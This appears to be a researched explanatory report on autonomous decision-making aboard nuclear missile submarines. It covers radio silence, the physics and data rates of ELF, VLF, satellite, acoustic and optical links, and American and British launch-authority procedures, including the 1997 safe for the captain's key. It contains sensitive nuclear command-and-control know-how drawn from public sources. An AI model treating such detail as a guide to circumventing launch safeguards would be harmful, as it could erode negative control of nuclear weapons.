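# Autonomous decision-making in nuclear-armed submarines and human control when communications are cut

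## Missile submarines, radio silence and the decisions at stake

A missile submarine, or SSBN, is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. Its crew hides it in the ocean for months and keeps the missiles ready in case a launch order comes. Navies also run attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines. Some of these carry, or are due to carry, nuclear cruise missiles.

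States put nuclear weapons on submarines because the locations of land-based weapons are known. An enemy who thought one attack could destroy every silo, bomber base and command post would have a reason to strike early. In his testimony to the United States Senate, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) described this as "a powerful incentive to strike us first". A submarine that nobody can find removes much of that incentive, since its missiles would survive the attack and could be used to retaliate. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts submerged missile submarines among the most survivable parts of any retaliatory force.

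Missile submarines survive by hiding. Ravnus, a consultant to the US Navy's security programme for these boats, recalls that the Navy wanted a programme that kept enemies from detecting a submarine at all, not one aimed only at helping it survive a fight. But hiding has a drawback, and the Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* describes the sea-based force as both the most survivable of the three American nuclear forces and the most brittle. If one boat on alert cannot communicate with commanders ashore, all its missiles become unavailable at once.

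### On patrol

Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1969. The crew works six hours on and six hours off, with "little to no contact with the outside world", according to the Royal Navy's *Silent night for the silent service* (2025). Patrols have grown very long. Fakti's *British Submarine Carrying Trident Missiles Sets Record* (2026) reported that HMS Vengeance, with about 140 people aboard, returned to its Scottish base on 15 November 2026 after roughly 217 days. Its designers planned for patrols of about three months, according to Mediafax's *Un submarin nuclear a petrecut 217 de zile în adâncuri* (2026). American missile submarines typically patrol for three months, according to the U.S. Naval Academy's *Deployment*. Two crews alternate on each boat to keep it at sea for up to eight months a year, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Interviews*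 (2021).

Through all of this the crew listens but does not transmit. *Preparing for Deployment*, Submarine Family's guide for British naval families, explains that an enemy can fix a submarine's exact position from one brief transmission. A boat on patrol therefore breaks silence only for urgent operational reasons. Crews of attack submarines can occasionally exchange emails with home, but crews of missile submarines never do.

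Crew members instead get a weekly message of up to 120 words, which they cannot answer (BFBS Forces News, 2026). Staff ashore read these messages first and may hold back news they judge too upsetting, according to Mediafax. More generally, apart from what the submarine's own sensors pick up, the crew learns about the outside world only from messages that someone ashore has chosen to send and that have actually arrived.

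### Three kinds of silence

Saying a submarine is "out of contact" can mean at least three different things, with very different consequences for who controls the weapons.

Missile submarines ordinarily keep radio silence, receiving messages but sending none. Political leaders can still order a launch or withhold the order, even though they hear nothing back.

A submarine may also temporarily stop receiving messages from shore, sometimes for an ordinary reason such as a deep dive, a failed antenna or a shore transmitter that is off the air. In *Set Condition 2SC*, Patton, a retired captain who commanded an American attack submarine, sketched a scale of contact states for attack submarines. In the loosest state, the crew checks the shore broadcast only every 8, 12 or 24 hours, and commanders accept that the boat is "entirely incommunicado" in between, in exchange for freedom of speed and depth.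 His scale was hypothetical, but he plainly did not regard a day without messages as an emergency. He modelled it on missile submarines, where he remembered formal readiness conditions that specified which outside connections the boat had to maintain at each stage of a patrol.

The third condition is a lasting loss of communications after an attack. The transmitters, the people authorized to use them, or both are gone, so nobody can send the submarine a new order or cancel one it has already received.

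The crew cannot easily tell a temporary loss of communications from the start of a lasting one, because they know how long the silence has gone on but not why. Leaders ashore cannot tell whether a silent submarine is working normally and keeping radio silence, has lost reception, or has sunk. If they send an order to stop, they may never learn whether anyone received it.

### The decisions, from steering to launch

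"Autonomous decision-making" aboard a submarine could mean anything from an autopilot to a doomsday machine, so it helps to sort the decisions into ascending levels.

| Decision | Who decides today | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and depth | The watch on duty, under the captain | Collision, grounding or loss of the boat |
| Navigation | The captain and navigator, within orders from shore | Grounding; a false launch position, which spoils a missile's aim |
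| Sorting sonar contacts | Sonar operators and the officer of the watch | Collision, or a hunter mistaken for a fishing boat |
| Evasion | The captain | Detection and pursuit, or loss of contact while the boat runs deep |
| Conventional weapons | The captain under standing rules, or commanders ashore | An attack on the wrong ship or target, possibly a war |
| Missile target data | Planners ashore, whose data the crew uses | A warhead on the wrong place |
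| Nuclear launch | The political leadership, with the crew carrying out the order | Nuclear war, or a deterrent that fails when leaders call on it |

The entries for the first four decisions follow from radio silence more than from any published rule. A headquarters that hears nothing from a boat cannot steer it or assess its sonar contacts, so the captain and the watch do both.

Captains and commanders ashore share responsibility for using conventional weapons. A captain under attack cannot wait for advice. But *Extending the Search for the Holy Grail*, from the Naval Submarine League, recounts that after the Cold War attack submarines also waited on station for orders to hit targets that had just appeared on land. In that role, commanders ashore make the decision. Nuclear targeting belongs even further from the submarine. According to Shanahan's summary of American doctrine, planning is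 one of the five functions of nuclear command, which is the president's authority exercised through the chain of command. Under American rules, only the president may order nuclear use, as Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice*.

A decision on one rung can affect the others. Suppose a sonar operator, or a program that sorts sounds for the operator, mistakes a merchant ship for a hunting warship, and the captain dives and runs. At that depth and speed the radio may receive nothing, so a routine error about a noise can cut the boat off from the only people who can order or forbid a launch. On Patton's scale, each step towards better contact requires the boat to give up some speed, depth or concealment. He thought a crew could hold the tightest state, which keeps the boat at periscope depth, for no more than several hours. A machine that controlled only depth could therefore affect whether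 a launch order arrived.

Crews also steer, navigate and classify sounds all day, so a navy can compare a program's choices with many human ones. But no submarine crew has ever fired a nuclear missile in war, so anyone who wanted to automate that decision could rely only on exercises and theory.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe how people and machines share decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the machine takes it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time.

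If software recommends an evasive turn and waits for the captain's order, the captain is in the loop. Such software is a decision aid, a program that sorts data or recommends an action that a person then takes or rejects. If the software turns the boat at once but the captain can countermand it, the captain is on the loop. How useful this control is depends on whether the captain has seconds or minutes to notice a mistake. If an uncrewed craft turns by itself while out of radio range, no human is in or on the loop.

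These terms describe how a person relates to a machine, but not which person is involved. In 2025, General Anthony Cotton, as commander of US Strategic Command, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reproduces his statement in full. For a submarine, that human could be the president, the captain or a sailor at a console, and a loss of contact cuts the president off from the other two.

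### Always and never

Launch authority is the legal right to order nuclear use, which is separate from the physical ability of the people beside the missiles to fire them. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, based his analysis of nuclear command on this distinction. He argued that every state hands over the ability at some point, whether or not it hands over the authority, and that states differ mainly in when they do it. By his account, American missile submarine crews in the Cold War could have used their weapons even when cut off from their leaders, and British crews still carry everything they need to launch.

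This seems to contradict Holland (1988), a retired American rear admiral, who wrote that no weapon can be used without a positive command from the president or a successor, and that without communications the weapon is ineffective. The two accounts fit together if Holland was giving the rule and Narang was describing what the equipment allowed. A crew may be able to do what it has no right to do. (A permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until somebody enters a code, is meant to close this gap. Narang notes that such locks have only ever promised to delay unauthorised use.)

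Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, made the problem of how wide to leave the gap famous with *Guarding the guardians* (1992), his book about civilian control of American nuclear weapons. It became known as the always/never problem: the weapons must always work when leaders order their use, even after a devastating attack, and must never go off by accident or without an order. Hays calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

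Feaver argued, and repeated to the Senate in 2017, that measures that help one side of this trade-off tend to hurt the other. Advance delegation, which permits officers to use nuclear weapons if leaders cannot be reached, undermines an enemy's plan to win by killing those leaders. It also raises the chance that a confused or disobedient officer uses a weapon when the leaders would not have wanted it used.

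This dilemma becomes acute for most nuclear forces in a crisis, but missile submarines face it every day of a patrol. Contact can fail at any time, so the government must decide beforehand what the crew will be able to do if it does. If the crew needs a code from shore and no one on shore is left to send it, the missiles cannot be launched and "always" fails. If the crew needs no code, "never" depends on procedure, the number of people who must cooperate, and their character.

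Software could make the launch decision independent of anyone's character. Feaver told the senators that engineers have for decades been able to build a launch system with no people in it, but that every generation of strategic leaders has thought the idea foolhardy. He said that people introduce risks of their own but may also catch mistakes.

### Control by the crew, control by the leadership

"Human control" means two things on a submarine, and much of the confusion about the subject comes from failing to distinguish them. One is control by the political leadership, which means that the people with launch authority can order nuclear use, forbid it and change their minds. The other is control by the crew, which means that people aboard must take part in any launch and can refuse.

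A missile submarine that has lost contact and needs no code from shore has complete human control in the second sense and none in the first. Its crew makes the decisions, and the president or prime minister cannot influence them. If the submarine has a lock whose code comes from shore, leaders can prevent a launch by withholding the code, but they still cannot cause one while the link is down. An uncrewed craft with a working link is the opposite of the first case, because leaders can direct it but nobody aboard can refuse a bad order. Both kinds of human control are lost only when the craft has neither a crew nor a link.

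The two can also conflict, because leaders who want firm control of the weapons need a crew that obeys, while those who rely on the crew as a last safeguard need people who will sometimes question what they receive. Feaver wanted both, asking whether subordinates would do what they were supposed to, "no more and no less", but with appropriate judgment. That is a lot to ask of 140 people who have heard nothing from home for months except one-way messages, and it is hard to see how to write it into a program.

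### How much outsiders can know

Nearly all the information that would settle these questions is secret. Narang says nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and that scholars, himself especially, often just infer them from a country's broader strategy. Feaver relied on deduction in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, written in the early 1990s, because reliable data on the newer nuclear states were so scarce. He warned the Senate that even American practice depends on details that outsiders cannot assess with confidence.

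The 217-day figure for HMS Vengeance's patrol is an estimate, because Britain's defence ministry does not publish patrol lengths. Analysts worked it out from the dates on which observers saw the boat leave and return. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists obtained American patrol counts through freedom-of-information requests. Kristensen (2009) counted 3,814 patrols from the first one in November 1960 to the end of 2008, and Kristensen (2018) found 27 in 2017. We cannot learn from these figures what a captain may do when messages stop reaching the boat.

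The evidence is therefore incomplete and comes from several kinds of sources. Physics determines what a radio signal can do in seawater, whatever governments claim. Official documents give the rules, or the part of them that a government is willing to publish. Retired officers describe practice as they remember it, and records of past incidents show what some crews did when information was missing or wrong. Experiments can test how people behave with automated systems, but not with real missiles involved.

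Differing definitions add to the confusion, especially about software. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders order or withhold nuclear use). Mishra and Reiner wrote the same month that AI had been part of nuclear operations for decades. They count the rule-based programs that identify missile launches in early-warning data as AI, while Shanahan seems to have meant newer, less predictable systems.

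## What messages can reach a submerged submarine

Seawater conducts electricity, so it is nearly opaque to radio waves. A wave's electric field pushes dissolved salt ions back and forth, and the resulting current turns the wave's energy into heat. Higher-frequency waves penetrate less deeply.

Physicists measure the loss by the skin depth, δ, the distance over which the field falls to 1/e of its strength, or about 37%:

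δ = √(2/(ωμσ))

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of water (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre, practically the same as in empty space) and σ is the conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre for typical seawater. The skin depth is about 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz and about 29 metres at 76 hertz. At 300 megahertz, in a band many military satellites use, it is under 2 centimetres, so a submarine has to get an antenna above the water to use those satellites.

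Each skin depth of seawater weakens a signal by 8.7 decibels, letting through only about 14% of the power that enters it. At 20 kilohertz, the signal loses 88 decibels before reaching an antenna 18 metres down. It would lose about 490 decibels by 100 metres, a factor of 10⁴⁹ in power. At 76 hertz, the loss over the same 100 metres is only 30 decibels, a factor of a thousand.

A stronger transmitter barely increases the depth a signal can reach. At 20 kilohertz, ten times the power (a gain of 10 decibels) adds about two metres. Lowering the frequency works better, but doubling the depth requires dividing the frequency by four. Lower frequencies also carry fewer bits per second and need much larger transmitting antennas.

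| Channel | Depth | Data rate | Direction | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely low frequency (ELF), 40–80 Hz | Several hundred feet | 0.03 bit/s in an early test | Shore to boat | Almost nothing |
| Very low and low frequency (VLF/LF), 14–60 kHz | Roughly 10–20 m, for the antenna | 50 to 200 bit/s | Shore or aircraft to boat | A shallow boat, or a wire near the surface |
| Satellite, through a mast | Periscope depth | 2,400 to 4,800 baud in 1995 | Both | The mast, and the boat's position if it transmits |
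| Expendable buoy | The boat can stay deep | A short message | Mostly boat to shore | The place where the buoy transmits |
| Sound | Any | Low over long distances | Both | Whoever sends |
| Blue-green laser | Perhaps hundreds of metres | Megabits per second, at short range | Both, in principle | Little, if the beam is narrow |

### Very low frequency, the main channel

The fullest public account of the American system is the US Navy's *Submarine Communications Shore Infrastructure*, an appendix to its 1995 *Submarine Communications Master Plan*. At the time, six VLF stations and seven LF stations around the world transmitted what the Navy called the backbone of its submarine broadcast, and NATO relied on the same bands. Each transmitter could carry up to four channels of 50 bits per second, or 200 bits per second in all.

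Staff ashore arranged the messages by priority into a continuous sequence that normally lasted two hours. Even with all four channels in use, this sequence held about 180 kilobytes, less than one phone photograph. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command could take over the broadcast at any time to send an emergency action message, which Hays defines as the encrypted directive carrying a president's nuclear order.

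Published figures for how deep VLF reaches vary. Báo Mới's *Hải quân Mỹ chi 1,13 tỉ USD đặt thêm 3 máy bay*, relaying the American defence site TWZ, gives about 18 metres for signals from the Navy's relay aircraft, and adds that the depth depends on the frequency, the water and the receiver. Other accounts range from 8 to 40 metres. Skin depth, which varies with frequency, explains some of this spread. At 3 kilohertz, the bottom of the VLF band, 40 metres of seawater weakens a signal by about 76 decibels, which is less than 18 metres does at 20 kilohertz. But the American broadcast started at 14 kilohertz, where 40 metres would weaken it by more than 160 decibels. The shallower figures are therefore more plausible for the stations that the Navy described.

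A submarine receiving VLF sends out no radio signal that could reveal it. It could hardly reply on the same band, because the antenna would have to be too large. Half a wavelength at 20 kilohertz is 7.5 kilometres, and shore stations need towers hundreds of metres high to transmit even inefficiently.

### Extremely low frequency, the bell

The United States built two extremely low frequency (ELF) transmitters, at Clam Lake in Wisconsin and Republic in Michigan, to reach submarines at their normal depth. They operated at 76 hertz, where a wave is about 3,900 kilometres long, so engineers strung antenna lines across tens of kilometres of poorly conducting bedrock and made the ground part of the antenna. Even with this antenna, the system radiated only a few watts, but submarines could receive its signals almost anywhere in the world.

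Extremely low frequency (ELF) radio carried very little data. *Long-Range Terrestrial Communications*, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop ELF, describes the test that established the method. A transmitter radiating less than one watt sent a twenty-character message at 0.03 bits per second to USS Tinosa, which was under way and submerged in the North Atlantic. At five bits a character, the message would take about 56 minutes. *The Bat, the Whale, and the Secretive ELF*, published by the Association of Old Crows, a society for electronic warfare specialists, gives estimates of 0.0001 to 1 bit per second for the later system.

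The Navy therefore used ELF as what it called a "bellringer", sending a short coded signal for the crew to come shallow and collect the real message on a faster channel. In *Extremely Low Frequency Communications Program*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described ELF as the only system that could keep continuous contact with submarines at their designed depths and speeds. Without it, missile submarines would have to operate much slower and shallower.

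The Navy closed both transmitters in 2004 but kept its missile submarines on patrol, so it must have either accepted that restriction or worked around it. Russia has an ELF transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that operates at 82 hertz. India has been adding ELF to its naval radio station, and China finished a very large ELF transmitter by 2020, officially for underground exploration.

### Wires, buoys and masts

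A VLF signal only has to reach a submarine's antenna, which can be a buoyant cable that floats up towards the surface while the boat tows it from deeper water. Thompson (1999), writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, described these cables as giving limited, receive-only contact at depth. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was then funding a floating array of many small antenna elements that would let a submarine send and receive by satellite without coming to periscope depth.

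A submarine that uses a wire to communicate must stay within certain speeds and depths. The Naval Submarine League's *What to Do?* proposed calling these limits the "connectivity envelope", by analogy with a submarine's safe manoeuvring limits. Whether a boat can make contact depends on the combination of its speed and depth, as well as on frequency, data rate and perhaps sea state.

To receive anything longer than a brief text, the submarine comes up and raises a mast. In 1995 American missile submarines carried two multipurpose masts for use at periscope depth, according to another appendix to the US Navy's plan. The UHF satellite link for submarines then ran at 4,800 baud, and a second link for targeting information ran at 2,400. Newer satellite systems are faster, but the submarine still has to stay close to the surface with a mast above the water, where a radar or a lookout may find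 it even if it sends nothing.

Buoys let a submarine send a message without transmitting from its own position. American attack submarines carried expendable buoys that rose to the surface and sent a message by satellite. One commercial model, which a crew can release as deep as 150 metres, stores up to two minutes of speech and can wait up to 99 hours before transmitting. After the longest delay, a boat moving at 5 knots could be more than 900 kilometres away, so the transmission would not reveal its position, but the message would be four days old.

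### The relay aircraft

Shore transmitters are enormous and their locations are known, so an enemy would probably attack them early in a nuclear war. The US Navy therefore also carries VLF transmitters on aircraft. Sixteen E-6B Mercury jets, based on the Boeing 707 airliner, currently fly this mission, which is called TACAMO ("Take Charge and Move Out").

According to Báo Mới, the E-6B aircraft transmits on waves many kilometres long by reeling out two wires, one about 8.5 kilometres long and the other about 1.5. It flies slowly in a tight circle above 6,000 metres so that the long wire hangs almost straight down. Together the wires are about half a wavelength long at 15 kilohertz, which is an efficient length for a transmitting antenna. The aircraft also carries satellite and high-frequency radios to receive the orders it passes on.

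The E-6Bs are old and hard to maintain. Aeronaut Media reports that Collins Aerospace is building three sets of equipment to replace their ageing high-power transmitters. The E-6B's successor is the E-130J Phoenix II, a converted C-130J-30 turboprop transport. According to TWZ's *Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js*, the Navy plans to buy 31 of them, including six for development, at an average of $732.8 million each, including research costs. The new aircraft will fly slower and lower than the E-6B jets, but they will be able to use many more airfields, which matters if an attack has destroyed the large ones.

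In April 2026 a Pentagon report described the programme as on track. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, disagreed in July. *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes the GAO's finding that the production decision had slipped by about a year, to April 2029, because integration risks identified in a 2024 assessment "have morphed into realities". Contractors were having to lighten existing equipment to fit the smaller aircraft. The GAO added that the programme office had provided no documents to support its more optimistic account.

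The Navy accepted the first E-130J airframe on 15 October 2026, according to Coughlan's *US Navy Accepts Next-Generation Aircraft To Modernize Strategic Communications*, an article from the Navy's own programme office. In November it ordered three more test aircraft for $1.13 billion, with the work due to finish in January 2030, as Naval Today's *US Navy awards $1.13 billion contract for three E-130J test aircraft* (2026) reported. Operational testing will not begin before June 2033, and the E-6Bs have to keep flying until the new fleet can take over. The airborne link to American missile submarines therefore depends on these 16 jets, whose design dates from the 1950s, for the rest of this decade.

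The new E-130J aircraft will trail a very similar antenna and transmit in the same band through the same seawater, so its signal will not be much faster or reach much deeper. The Navy is buying it to improve the chance that somebody can still transmit after an attack.

### Sound and light

Sound travels well in water, and a deep submarine can send and receive it. But it covers only about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres, and a reply takes as long. Radio crosses the same distance in about three thousandths of a second. High-pitched sound can carry more data but dies out sooner. JANUS, the standard for digital sound signals that NATO approved in 2017, has a range of up to 28 kilometres.

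Submarine crews avoid making noise because anyone with a hydrophone could detect it. The American and Russian navies have reportedly placed sound transmitters on the seabed, wired to shore, so that nearby submarines can stay in touch. But a submarine must stay near a transmitter to use it, and an enemy who learned the transmitters' locations would know where to search.

Light is the remaining candidate, because seawater absorbs blue-green light much less than other colours. Optimists have suggested that a laser could reach submarines 500 to 700 metres down. But as late as 2009, no laser of the right colour was efficient enough to use on a satellite, and DARPA was still trying to build one. A satellite or aircraft would also have to know roughly where to point the laser, and the patrol is meant to keep the submarine's location secret from everyone.

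Light already works well over short distances. *Hydromea and Equinor prove subsea wireless link from seabed to cloud* (Oxford, 2026) reports a trial off Norway in which optical modems collected data from seabed sensors and underwater vehicles and passed it to shore. Hydromea, the manufacturer, claims the modem can send up to 10 megabits per second and operate at depths approaching 6,000 metres, though the light itself travels only a short way. Kyocera has shown 5.2 gigabits per second in fresh water, according to ServerNews' *Hydromea и Equinor продемонстрировали широкополосную передачу данных с морского дна в облако*. To use these links, a submarine would in effect have to dock at a fixed station or beside another craft.

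Navies would like a link that an enemy cannot detect. *Autonomy as a capability multiplier*, from the Royal Institution of Naval Architects (RINA), describes a programme funded by the British government in which two companies, MarineAI and ZeroUSV, are to use uncrewed surface vessels with acoustic equipment to keep covert contact with craft below. The article includes no range, data rate or test result, so it shows that Britain wants such a link but not yet that the system works. An obvious weakness is that an enemy who suspected a surface vessel of relaying messages to a submarine could follow the vessel.

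Researchers at MIT have tried a method that needs no relay at the surface. An underwater loudspeaker makes tiny vibrations on the surface of the sea, and a radar above detects them. It worked in waves up to about 20 centimetres high, but larger waves masked the signal.

### Which limits engineers can move

The conductivity of seawater determines how quickly a radio signal of a given frequency fades, and the speed of sound in seawater determines how long a sound takes to arrive. Engineers cannot change the conductivity or appreciably increase the speed of sound, but other constraints on communication are more flexible.

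In 1995 the Navy reported that it had tested an improved ELF code on a deployed submarine. The code allowed messages 4 or 13 times as long in the same transmission time, at slightly shorter range. The Navy was also considering better coding and compression for VLF, so that receivers could pick up a weaker signal. Quieter receivers, cables that stay near the surface at higher speed, smaller masts and more efficient lasers are also engineering problems. Money and politics matter as well, since the United States chose to close a working ELF system.

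These improvements start from a very low data rate, so even a thirteenfold increase from 0.03 bits per second gives less than half a bit per second. Whether a link is covert depends as much on the enemy's sensors as on the sender's equipment, so a navy can never be sure that a link will stay covert.

### What fits through the link

Suppose a submarine receives 200 bits per second, the full capacity of the 1995 broadcast, and every bit arrives correctly. A 100-character order at eight bits a character takes 4 seconds to arrive. A one-megabyte sonar recording takes 11 hours. An AI model with 10 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), stored at 16 bits each, takes about 25 years.

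| Link | 100-character order | One-megabyte sonar recording | 10-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF test, 0.03 bit/s | 7 hours | 8 years | 170,000 years |
| VLF broadcast, 200 bit/s | 4 seconds | 11 hours | 25 years |
| 1995 satellite link, taken as 4,800 bit/s | Under a second | 28 minutes | 1 year |
| Short-range optical link, 10 Mbit/s | Under a second | Under a second | 4.4 hours |

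The VLF figure for the sonar recording makes the system look more capable than it is, because VLF works only from shore to submarine. Shore could send a boat the sound of a new enemy ship in 11 hours, but a boat that recorded a strange ship could not send the sound back by VLF.

An order to launch or hold fire is short enough to send over almost any working channel. The links to missile submarines are very well suited to sending such orders, but most proposals for controlling software remotely need a different kind of link.

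### Supervising, acknowledging and correcting from shore

A person ashore who wanted to be "on the loop" for a submarine's software could more easily stop it than monitor it. A ten-bit code for "switch the system off" would take under six minutes to send even at 0.03 bits per second, and a fraction of a second by VLF. But the person would not know when to send it, because the submarine does not transmit, so the sonar picture, the software's recommendation and the captain's reaction all stay aboard.

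A two-way sound link would ease this only at close range. At a range of 1,000 kilometres, a question and its answer take 22 minutes in total, during which a 50-knot torpedo could travel 34 kilometres. Operators in Australia controlled a British uncrewed underwater vehicle in 2025, but that required two-way communication, which a missile submarine on patrol avoids.

In ordinary computer networks, the receiver confirms which messages arrived and the sender repeats the rest. A submarine keeping radio silence cannot send confirmations, so staff ashore have to repeat important messages without knowing whether the first copy arrived. The Navy pays the Johns Hopkins laboratory to measure how reliably its communication links reach missile submarines. Staff ashore could use those measurements to estimate how likely a typical message is to arrive, but not to confirm that a particular submarine had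 received a particular message.

Staff ashore can correct faulty software during a patrol only within narrow limits. They could tell the crew to turn off a function or change a threshold. They could also send a 10-kilobyte patch in about seven minutes at 200 bits per second, but this would occupy a broadcast that other boats need, and nobody ashore could confirm that the patch had installed properly. VLF is far too slow for replacing a large model. Even with a mast up and an assumed satellite rate of a megabit per second, sending a 10-billion-parameter model would take 44 hours, and Patton thought a crew could hold periscope depth for several hours at most. If engineers found a serious fault a week after the boat sailed, the practical remedy would be to tell the crew to stop using the software until the boat came home, which could mean seven months without it on a patrol like HMS Vengeance's.

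Any AI aboard therefore has to run on the boat's own computers. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick reaches the same conclusion for surface warships, which have far better links. He argues that satellite contact can fail at any time, that transmitting can draw enemy fire, and that a system which fails when the network drops "has no place at sea". Babick is a retired naval officer who now works for EdgeRunner, a company whose business is AI that runs locally, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The arithmetic still supports it, more strongly for a submarine than for a destroyer.

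Running a model aboard is not especially hard. RINA quotes MarineAI's director of engineering as saying that trained software for vessels typically runs on compact embedded processors, whereas training it can take far more computing power. So developers would normally train and test the model ashore, and the boat would sail with a fixed copy. The model would have to handle new ships, noises and enemy tactics using only what it had learned before departure. A crew could perhaps retrain a small model at sea on the boat's recordings, but the boat would then be relying on a version that nobody ashore had tested.

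## Who can launch when no order arrives: official procedures

Commanders ashore can get a launch order to a submarine in seconds if any of them survive to send it. If no order arrives, the crew's options depend on rules and equipment that each government settled beforehand. The main questions for each state are who holds launch authority, what physically stops the crew from launching alone, and what is supposed to happen if contact never returns. Retired officers have described the American and British arrangements in some detail. The evidence on Russia is less complete, and the evidence on the other six nuclear states is mostly thin.

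### The American launch order

The American president holds launch authority, which passes to a legal successor if the president dies. A missile submarine's crew learns of a launch decision through an emergency action message. Mel Lyman, a retired captain who managed a weapons safety programme at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, wrote the best public account of what happens next. He wrote it partly to correct *Crimson Tide*, a film in which a submarine's captain and second-in-command fight over whether to fire.

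A single launch message must serve every American nuclear force, because a president facing a disabling attack might have time to approve only one. The message must be short but still identify which forces are to fire, the countries and targets, and a common strike time. It also contains an authentication value, which must exactly match a sealed copy that two people aboard the submarine jointly control.

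Besides the match, the message had to follow the exact format, decode properly in every part, and make sense in the circumstances. This last test required judgment. An authenticated order to destroy a country during a time of complete calm would presumably have made a captain hesitate, but he could not have broken radio silence to confirm the order.

The captain then announced over the boat's loudspeakers that leaders had directed the release of nuclear weapons. The executive officer, the second in command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone circuit, and the weapons crew had to hear both before they could comply. Crews use different wording in drills.

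Before October 1997, only people enforced these rules. A captain could not launch without the others, but Lyman mentions no physical barrier that would have stopped a whole crew from launching together. The safety devices inside the warheads would not have stopped them either. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes sensors that keep an American warhead from detonating unless it has gone through the conditions of a real flight, but an unauthorized launch would produce those same conditions.

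### The safe for the captain's key

From the 1960s, the United States fitted many of its other nuclear weapons with locks called permissive action links, but the submarine force resisted them for decades. Its officers argued that a lock would be redundant because a submarine launch is so complicated and takes so many people.

American crews already needed an authenticated message before they could lawfully fire, and the unlock code can travel in the same message. A lock therefore makes retaliation less certain only if the crew would otherwise have fired without a valid order, or if the lock itself fails. This weakens an objection that defenders of the old system can also raise, based on the always/never problem, that a lock might prevent a retaliation the president wanted.

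The policy changed after the Cold War. In 1992 Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led a commission that reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons. For submarines, it recommended locking a critical component of the launch system in a safe on board and sending the crew the combination only with the order to launch. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told the Navy to comply, and President Clinton later made the requirement a presidential directive.

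The Navy had to ensure that the safe did not delay a launch or lengthen the emergency message. Crews still had to be able to test their equipment, fire test missiles while carrying real ones, and jettison a missile in an emergency. The change also could not affect any equipment that the United States shared with Britain, which had bought the same missile system.

The Navy locked a key that the captain needs for a launch in a safe. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens the door, so one broken lock cannot prevent a launch. A team from shore sets the combination in two groups, each of which knows only half. The crew works out the whole combination from a code in the emergency action message while other preparations continue. The Navy installed the system on every missile submarine in the summer of 1997, and it took full effect on 1 October.

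Most accounts therefore give the right date but often misdescribe what was installed. World Socialist Web Site (2007), relaying a BBC investigation, reported that the Navy had put permissive action links on all its submarine missiles by 1997. Lyman insists that the safe is a form of "use control" and not a permissive action link, because it holds one key and does not lock individual missiles. The difference affects how much the safe can prevent, since a crew with tools and weeks at sea might eventually break into it. Lyman does not estimate how long that would take. Narang's remark that locks can be relied on only to delay unauthorised use seems to apply here too.

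Lyman also says that the commission considered the fear of a rogue crew and rejected it. The safe was meant to give the captain a second, independent proof that an order was real. Separate organisations create and distribute the authentication value and the unlock code, and only the top command centres hold both, so someone who stole only one could not forge a complete order. Lyman spent his career in this community and may have been inclined to defend its crews. But whatever the reason for the safe, it made it harder for a crew to launch on its own, which previously only rules and other people had stood in the way of.

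The United States has published no instructions for a crew that permanently loses contact, and Lyman does not discuss the case. The procedures he describes imply that a crew with no message has no authentication and no combination, so a crew that follows the rules would not launch. As far as the public record shows, loss of contact does not by itself authorise a launch. The United States tries to prevent a lasting loss of contact through a line of presidential successors, several command centres and the relay aircraft.

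This arrangement moves some of the physical ability to start a launch from the boat to the command centres that hold both codes. If every lawful decision-maker were dead but one of those centres survived, its officers might be able to compose an order that submarine crews would accept as genuine, and whatever would prevent this is secret.

### Britain: no code from outside

*United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) is the fullest public account of the British system. Gower, a retired rear admiral, commanded two submarines and was later the defence ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command and control. He used only information that was already public because, he explained, he did not want to go to prison.

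In Britain, only the prime minister can order a launch. In a crisis, the prime minister may name deputies to take over the decision if he or she dies. Military officers can advise on whether an option is feasible but have no formal role in deciding whether to use it, which Gower says sets Britain apart from all other nuclear states.

The prime minister would send the order from one of several secure sites, mainly a bunker deep beneath the defence ministry in London. The order contains codes for the chosen targets and the time of launch, and two specially cleared operators handle it together at every stage. Aboard the submarine, two officers authenticate and decode it with separate sets of cryptographic material. Neither of them is the captain, so a captain who wanted to pass off a false order would have to deceive or recruit both.

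No physical or electronic lock on a British Trident submarine requires a code from outside the boat. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, Lord Kennet asked whether the new Trident missiles would have coded locks, and the minister replied that he did not comment in detail on command arrangements. The 2007 BBC investigation found that Britain had no such locks and that an attempt to introduce one in 1966 had failed. Gower attributes the lack of coded locks to the government's plan for a lasting loss of contact. That plan is meant to work even if London has been destroyed, which it could not do if a launch required a code from there.

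Nobody can redirect or destroy a missile once it has launched, and the prime minister could not count on a cancellation reaching the submarine in time. Gower says advisers would therefore recommend delaying the order until the last safe moment if there was any doubt.

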